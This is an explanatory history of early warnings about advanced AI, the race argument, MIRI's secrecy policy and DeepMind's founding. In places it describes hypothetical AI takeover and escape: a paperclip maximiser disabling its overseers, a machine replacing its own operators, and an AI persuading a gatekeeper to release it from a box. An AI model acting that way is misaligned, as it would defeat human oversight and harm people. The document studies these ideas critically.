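# Secrecy about the dangers of advanced AI, and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by people who knew of them

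## What was known about the dangers of advanced AI before the leading laboratories existed?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and are known as frontier laboratories. Founders of all three had said, before or while starting them, that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Critics accuse the founders of concealing what they knew about the danger, while defenders reply that they had talked about it openly for years. Resolving the dispute requires knowing what each founder believed, whom they told, what they kept back and why. It also requires knowing what the public could already read on the subject, which was a great deal, before DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

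Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A program that can only play chess is not AGI. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's 2023 history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Makers and humanity may want different things, so a system could do what its makers intend and still be a disaster for everyone else.

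### A public worry

Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to replace humans as the ruling species and proposed destroying them all. The idea became more plausible with the invention of computers. Alan Turing (1951) discussed it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he presented on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. Turing said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, and he called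 this a "new danger" that "can give us anxiety".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, gave a fuller account than Turing of how things could go wrong in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*. He began with draughts-playing programs that learned from their own games and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them. The programmers no longer followed every step by which the machine reached its move. This hardly matters in a board game, but Wiener warned that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do damage before anyone sees a reason to switch it off. It will also pursue the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from the one they intended. Wiener imagined a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games with badly chosen rules for victory. It might win a real war by those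 rules even though the country was destroyed. He concluded that people should check, before they start such a machine, that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". The problem of ensuring this is now called the alignment problem.

IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes Wiener recalling a decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new developments.

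The statistician Irving John Good added the idea that made the problem look urgent. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) named this an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the paper's opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good believed that the machine might escape control and that humanity should hurry to build it, and many of the people who later founded AI companies took much the same position.

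Muehlhauser's quotations show that Good was still considering the danger in 1970. He rejected the idea that the operators could always pull the plug, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and then replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

The main arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous were all public by the time Vernor Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, doubted that anyone could confine it, and listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results. I can find one partial exception to this openness in the early record.

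Bostrom and others worked out many later ideas on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Subscribers had agreed to keep their early discussions private, which was ordinary for a mailing list, and members later published the arguments.

### A small circle

In 2000 the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. Its emphasis later moved from building a superintelligence to warning about the dangers, and it became famous for those warnings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe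 from an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom worked on the same questions from Oxford. His *Existential Risks* (2002) placed machine intelligence among the technologies that might decide whether humanity has a future. In a 2003 paper he introduced the field's best-known thought experiment, in which someone gives a superintelligent system the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. It also works out that its overseers would try to stop it, so even without malice it has a reason to disable them first. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it achieve the goal.

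All this was public, but few people were paying attention. In 2009 Katja Grace, who later ran surveys of AI researchers, stayed for a few months with the people in California who worried about AI. Grace was not yet convinced and argued with them a lot. There were about twenty of them in the South Bay, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. That year Grace also attended the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI then in its fourth year. Even in 2014 most people in the circle thought the danger was at least a decade away, and some doubted that early work on it could help.

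Outsiders were more skeptical. Burden and colleagues recount that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took catastrophic risks seriously and wrote a book about them, put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Kurzweil himself expected the arrival of superhuman AI to go well.

Surveys give some idea of how common the worry was among researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI existed. The respondents put the chance that superhuman AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. They were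 asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how likely various long-run outcomes were. The median answer for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%. The respondents were hopeful on the whole, with medians of 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. Still, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and only 12% wanted less.

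The 5% estimate is uncertain. Four in five of those invited did not reply, and although Grace and colleagues found only small demographic differences between repliers and non-repliers, they could not rule out a difference in opinions. They also found that the wording of a question changed the dates people forecast. But the estimate shows that ordinary machine-learning researchers were willing to assign a probability to extinction when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not exist. The estimates have not fallen since. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

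This history shows that AI executives did not invent the extinction story to advertise their products. The researcher David Krueger called the theory that they did "demonstrably false" in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. Companies may still have found the story useful, even though the idea was old and sincere. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American and European policy documents of 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, it adds, the President of the European Commission repeated the words of an open letter from the heads of AI companies and, moments later, praised voluntary rules for the industry. This sequence of events cannot establish that anybody planned it.

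The founders could have concealed specific information, such as their own estimates of the danger or the results of their own tests, but not the general idea that advanced AI might kill everyone, which had been broadcast on the radio in some form as early as 1951.

### Four things that people call secrecy

A researcher may withhold work because it poses an information hazard, the usual term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default.

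A company may also withhold work because it is valuable. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train its models may keep the method secret from competitors, as a chip manufacturer would, even if the method is harmless.

Understatement, by contrast, means saying less in public about a danger than one believes or says in private. It is harder to establish than it looks, as two texts by Good show. In a 1959 research report for IBM, Good wrote that intelligent machines might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an essay in a book of scientists' speculations, mentions overpopulation, unemployment and possible conflict between rival machines, but not extermination, and calls the whole project "cheap at the price". The omission is weak evidence of understatement, because the essay's notes refer readers to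 the IBM report.

Lastly, an organisation may stop other people from speaking, for example with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise a company, often after they leave it. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up millions of dollars in equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI after he left.

Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. An unpublished paper shows that somebody held something back, but not whether the motive was danger or profit. Telling the two apart requires a record of the reasons people gave at the time, or a pattern, such as a laboratory publishing its risky results and keeping only its lucrative ones. People who withhold their methods may still speak openly about the danger. MIRI kept its research private while its staff warned anyone they could reach about extinction. A contract that silences former staff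 shows that a company feared criticism, but that criticism could as easily be about pay or management as about extinction. A private email in which a founder worries about the end of the world proves that the founder was aware of the danger, but it proves concealment only if the founder deliberately kept that worry, or the facts behind it, from people who had a claim to know.

### The race argument

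Why would anyone who believed all this start an AI company? Every one of the three foundings relied on some form of the race argument, which holds that careful people should build a dangerous technology first because someone will build it anyway. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do. (Factual: a prediction.)
2. The character of whoever gets there first makes a large difference to whether it ends in catastrophe. (Factual.)
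3. We would be more careful than the likely alternatives, and our joining will not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit. (Factual, though it is partly a judgement about oneself.)
4. It is right to impose a risk on everyone, without asking them, if doing so makes the total risk smaller. (Moral.)

Versions of the first step go back to at least the 1960s. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation led by a superhuman machine would dominate the others, so some nation would eventually build one. Vinge thought that laws against such machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion in 1988 for a different reason. He argued that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a civilisation without them would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or something else it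 was too weak to stop.

None of these writers establishes the remaining steps. Cade and Vinge argued that the race would happen, but that doesn't show that a well-meaning entrant improves it. The third step is the most open to objection, because every entrant can believe it at once. If three groups each join to be the careful one, each gives the other two a reason to hurry, and by acting on the prediction in the first step they make it more likely to come true. A founder can answer that one more competitor changes little in a race that governments and large companies would run regardless. The strength of that answer depends on how many serious competitors there were at the time, which differed in 2010, 2015 and 2021.

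The argument also supports both secrecy and openness. A group trying to stay ahead of less careful rivals has a reason to keep its methods secret, and perhaps to play down how close it thinks the goal is. But the fourth step exposes the public to a risk it never agreed to, which gives the public a strong claim to know what the builders believe about that risk.

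## Why did some safety researchers keep their own work secret?

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Its staff wanted to make advanced AI safe, and they feared that a good enough theory of safe AI would also help people build the dangerous kind. They knew of a precedent from 1939, when a few physicists had tried to keep the discoveries behind the atomic bomb out of the scientific journals. MIRI had published Katja Grace's study of that attempt in 2015.

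### Physicists and the chain reaction

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw in 1933 how an atomic bomb might be possible. If a neutron striking an atom made it release two more neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and the reaction would grow until it released enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilárd proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

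In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. This process, fission, might sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

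In February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the number that mattered.

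His friends then sent the French a proper plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could build such a bomb or keep such a secret.

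Joliot refused. According to Weart, he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. His team also feared that if rivals published first, they would lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A mistaken American news report had led them to think that the important facts were already leaking. These were sensible reasons, and several would apply to any voluntary pact among competitors.

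In April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research into nuclear energy in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, goes further and attributes several countries' nuclear weapons programmes to the paper.

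Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had broken out. Szilárd persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed to plutonium and the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. He also pressed Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Carbon could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper but gave way when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. By that summer a committee of physicists was vetting every American fission paper, with no government involvement.

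MIRI concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. MIRI added that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), gives mixed evidence on how hard it was to keep information from rivals. Some important results appeared in prominent journals, and the countries that could have used them failed to notice. But Soviet scientists guessed that America was building a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals, and Soviet spies then obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of documents. Ord suspects that secrets would be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a company.

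Szilárd was trying to keep a few specific results from one enemy for a few years. AI safety researchers who copied him had a harder task because they had no single enemy, they did not know which of their results were dangerous, and the people they most feared helping included well-meaning colleagues at AI companies.

### True information that does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave such worries a vocabulary. He listed many types of information hazard, all of them risks from spreading true information. Four matter most here:

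- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Once a capable team knows that a fission bomb is possible, it may be able to work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. A would-be attacker has countless options, and experts who discuss the worst ones save the attacker the trouble of searching.
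- A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, which can give people dangerous new abilities even if nobody is anyone's enemy.

Bostrom's list also includes the intellectual property hazard, the risk that a competitor will get a firm's secrets. A company could therefore truthfully call an ordinary trade secret an information hazard, so an outsider who hears the phrase still has to ask whom the information would hurt.

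He thought the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large, and that publishing more is sometimes the cure for dangerous half-knowledge. He therefore did not conclude that researchers should generally keep quiet. He also warned that secrecy has often served special interests, citing Arthur Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz, whose 1989 essay is the subject of *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, argued that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, even for a country competing with an adversary to develop technology.

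### The AI box and the deleted post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was already keeping secret the conversations from a role-playing game about AI. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers locked it in a "box", a computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. From 2002 he offered to play the AI against volunteers. The gatekeeper had to talk to him for two hours, and won by refusing to let him out. Neither player could reveal anything but the result unless both agreed. A page called *AI-Box Experiment* lists five games, three of which the AI player won.

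Readers were baffled. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quoted one who said that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages, and another who suspected that the tests were fake. He kept the winning arguments secret mainly because he expected anyone who read one to reply that they would have resisted it, whereas a bare result would make them wonder. The secrecy may have been good psychology, but it made the games poor evidence. In *About the AI box experiment*, a forum discussion, one reader refused to be convinced of anything about the conversations without seeing them. Another answered, correctly, that even a transcript might be forged. Still, a transcript would have let people look for signs of a trick and helped anyone who wanted to train better gatekeepers.

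In July 2010 Yudkowsky tried to suppress an idea because he thought it might hurt people. A user called Roko had posted an argument on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might have a reason to punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. If the argument were right, reading it could put someone in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. He later explained that he had not thought the argument was correct, but had worried that some variant of it might work. The ban made the idea, known as "Roko's basilisk", one of the best-known things about LessWrong, and many people first heard of it as an idea the forum had banned.

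Bostrom's paper, published the following year, describes how clumsy suppression shows an adversary that an idea is valuable. Ord gives the example of the American government's official account of the atomic bomb project, published in 1945. The government removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line, found the gap and learned that the problem was important.

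### Openness now and openness later

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked more broadly whether AI developers should share what they know. He thought the answer depended heavily on how far ahead one looked.

In the short run, nearly any kind of openness helps, because published code and ideas are easy to copy and more people can use them. The effects are less clear over a somewhat longer period. Firms may spend less on research if they cannot keep the results to themselves, but researchers who share their findings waste less effort repeating each other's work. Bostrom tentatively thought that a laboratory that became more open would speed up progress a little, and that faster progress would be good on balance.

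Bostrom saw the long run differently because openness could make the end of a race to build superintelligence more dangerous. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do this and still be ahead. If a dozen rivals have the same code, a developer that stops will lose its lead, and at least one of the others may well go ahead without the safety work. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders check the developers' safety work. Bostrom thought this check valuable because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

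His verdict therefore varied with what the developers were sharing:

| What developers share | Long-run benefit | Long-run danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | A small group is less likely to monopolise AI | A closer race, with less time to stop for safety |
| Safety methods | More people can find and fix problems | Little, unless the methods give away other secrets |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
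| Goals and governance | Rivals trust each other more and cut fewer corners | Little |

A post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, uses this analysis to propose a compromise in which developers would decide separately whether to share technical information, such as code and papers, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines. Bostrom also considered being open at first and closing later, when secrecy would matter more. But nobody can rely on a promise to share from someone who plans to stop.

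The table's second row has a weak point, because a method for making AI systems safe might also show people how to make them more powerful, and its inventors might not know this for years.

### MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI thought it faced this difficulty. In 2017 it had begun a research programme to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct from the start, rather than only patch existing systems. Its researchers hoped these would be an alternative to the usual method of training, in which a computer makes a huge number of small corrections to a neural network and nobody knows quite what the result has learned. If MIRI found such foundations, they would interest everyone who wanted to build AI.

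Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" from then on. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. They could later publish a finding, share it with other closed safety groups, or share it with groups that had shown a strong commitment to security and the common good. Visitors and outside collaborators would see less than before.

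To explain the danger, Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for an answer instead of a single rounded number. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the invention of machine learning, which can. MIRI's theory might resemble either one. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which ideas an insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He granted that this worry would matter less if AGI was close, since companies would then have little time to use a new theory. But his colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

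Soares was also worried because some researchers, himself included, had noticed that they flinched from new ideas until they had considered how someone might misuse them. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared without a tedious procedure and the whole group's active support. The new policy let them explore an idea before worrying about its misuse. The evidence for this benefit was their own testimony, and Soares gave no measure of whether the closed sessions produced better research.

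Other reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. Soares also thought that half-finished theories were of little use to outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism intuitively and wrote hundreds of pages about it before James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations, which most scientists could reasonably wait for.

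Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, said the step might be useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI's own charter predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

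### The price of secrecy

MIRI's supporters saw many of the drawbacks at once, and Soares had already listed several. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), Ben Pace called the policy very bad for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about making progress. A doctoral student working on related problems feared spending years reaching insights that MIRI already had. Soares accepted that the policy would harm collaboration with such people, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job. That would help a few, but most people who might have built on MIRI's work would never join it.

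Donald Hobson, another commenter, worried about newcomers, because many of the people who would eventually solve the problem were probably not researchers yet and learned the subject by reading what MIRI published. He suggested putting rough notes online once MIRI was confident they were safe. Soares's reasons do not rule this out for older or less sensitive work, though somebody would have had to spend time deciding what was safe.

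The loss of outside criticism was more serious. Soares admitted that MIRI would get less scientific feedback, and offered no remedy. He thought outsiders would lose little, because people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. But he also admitted that his own papers explained this badly, which suggests that clearer writing might have made them more useful. MIRI also needed critics more than most laboratories did. An engineer who builds a bad image classifier finds out when it mislabels pictures. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, and Soares acknowledged that at the time it could support its claims of progress mostly with abstract arguments and only weakly with demonstrations. According to Bostrom, people deceive themselves most easily in this situation.

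Soares conceded that donors would also find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money, and replied that MIRI was now less short of funds. This explains how MIRI could afford the policy, but doesn't help a donor decide. Outsiders had to take MIRI's word for how the research was going, because they couldn't tell an unpublished breakthrough from an unpublished failure. Soares expected MIRI to suffer most of these drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would speed up the research considerably.

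### What came of it

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, quoted this in a later account of its strategy.

Finding new foundations for AI was a long shot, and MIRI might have failed just as completely in public, so its failure does not prove that secrecy was a mistake. But because the work was secret, other researchers could not learn which approaches had been dead ends, or judge whether MIRI had abandoned a good one too soon. Outsiders also cannot check whether secrecy sped up the work, as Soares had predicted, so Clark's experiment produced little data. Meanwhile, the most striking advances came from AI companies training ever larger neural networks, the approach MIRI had been trying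 to find an alternative to.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans and argued with other safety researchers, much of it in public. The reaction to ChatGPT then changed its view of what was possible. According to Bourgon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some staff more than they had expected, and politicians and the public took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking attendees, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom.

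At the start of 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI would seek an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decided to. One colleague disagreed in the same document, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that officials needed better technical evidence more than philosophical arguments. MIRI had stopped trying to persuade people in 2018, but it was now trying to persuade the general public, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for that audience called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

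## What did DeepMind's founders believe about the danger, and whom did they tell?

The Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) gave $10,000 to Shane Legg, a doctoral student, for his work on superintelligent machines. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, and Mustafa Suleyman, an activist whom Hassabis had known since childhood.

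The fullest recent account of the founding is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore good evidence of how Hassabis remembers his motives, though his memory may not match what they were. By contrast, Hassabis refused to be interviewed for *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by the journalist Hal Hodson in *1843* magazine, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously.

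### Legg's warnings

Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics about AIXI, an imaginary agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it gives theorists an exact model of a machine that is good at pursuing almost any goal. Legg also discussed what such machines would mean for the world. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him as calling superintelligent AI "something approaching absolute power". The FAQ attributes the phrase to interviews, though it probably comes from the thesis.

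On Halloween 2009 Legg explained the danger more plainly to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance human beings, hosted the meeting. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) described the talk two days later. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be very fast, researchers would have powerful algorithms for training neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops. But nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", a design that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

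Hassabis knew about these worries from the start. He met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby. It is unclear whether this was the Halloween lecture. TIME reports that they met in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers.

In 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, Legg answered written questions about AI risk for LessWrong. Assuming no war or other disaster, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built AI badly. Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually, and that technology would probably be involved. As for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he wrote: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate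 of this."

Legg's estimate applied only to badly made AI, and he gave a wide range because he did not know the answer, so it should not be quoted as a 50% forecast of doom. But even the low end of his range equals the median probability that machine-learning researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome in the 2016 survey. Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about such diseases.

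Legg's answers give part of the reason for building AGI despite the danger. He thought researchers faced a chicken-and-egg problem, because they could not make a machine safe before they knew roughly how it would work. Abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. This is a reasonable argument for studying AGI and safety together, but a weaker one for building AGI, as one LessWrong reader objected, since people can study a range of possible designs and look for safe ones before they build any.

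Suleyman's worries differed from Legg's and Hassabis's. A *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the Millicosm newsletter describes Legg talking about radical life extension and Hassabis dreaming of solving protein folding, while Suleyman asked nurses what they needed and learned that they needed better pagers. The reviewer concludes that Suleyman never believed in superintelligence. But in Mallaby's account, he consistently pressed the others about AI's effects on society and was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics and safety board.

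### The investors

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference paid for by Peter Thiel, the billionaire who became DeepMind's first large investor. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and the talk was a pretext for meeting Thiel. The Millicosm review, following Mallaby, adds that Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the man who was warning most insistently that AGI might kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

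At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said that he was less worried about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, who championed it when most people thought AI was a dead end.

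Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype and was a major donor to MIRI, also invested in DeepMind. In a long published exchange about whether MIRI's work was useful (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits", and compared his outlook to that of a patient with a terminal disease who is trying to survive. He wanted researchers to develop safety tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave abnormally. He also wanted many more safety-conscious groups, commercial or not, and knew of only two to five. These views gave him an obvious reason to invest in an AGI company whose chief scientist shared his worry.

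Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the same phone call and was more doubtful. Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He was questioning whether anyone yet understood the danger well enough to work on it, not denying it.

In August 2011, Tallinn also told a conference in Copenhagen that people would soon create AI, and that he feared it would wipe out humanity once it surpassed humans. An audience member who admitted knowing little about the subject wrote about the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

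Elon Musk seems to have heard about the danger from Hassabis. According to Cade Metz and colleagues at *The New York Times*, Musk told Hassabis he wanted to settle Mars partly as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind. In 2014 he said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he considered potentially dangerous, and not to make money.

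None of these three could fairly claim that DeepMind had hidden the danger from him.

### How secret was the company?

Hassabis was open with at least some people about wanting to build AGI. His talk at the summit was called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and DeepMind's logo was on the first slide, three months before he officially founded the company. Hodson describes him stalling just before he said "AGI", as if he had only then noticed how ambitious it sounded. He spoke about method, arguing that AI researchers should copy the general ways in which the brain processes information, rather than the brain's wiring or the hand-written rules of older AI.

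The plain public warnings came mostly from Legg, and a reader who didn't know him could easily have missed their connection to DeepMind. The introduction to his 2011 answers mentions his thesis, his prize and his work with Hutter, but not the company he had co-founded. Legg may have wanted it left out, or the interviewer may not have thought to include it. Either way, readers had no reason to suspect that he was also trying to build the kind of AI he was warning about.

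Legg told TIME in 2023 that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what the risks were, to see how they reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". He did not say when he began doing this, so he may not have done it in DeepMind's first years. Lila Ibrahim, later DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

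Academics could also follow some of the research. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a system playing the Atari game *Breakout* at the largest machine-learning conference. In his 2011 answers, Legg had suggested a sign that human-level AI was less than five years away. It was a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind's system learned a handful of games from raw perception, but it learned each one separately and did not apply what it learned to the others.

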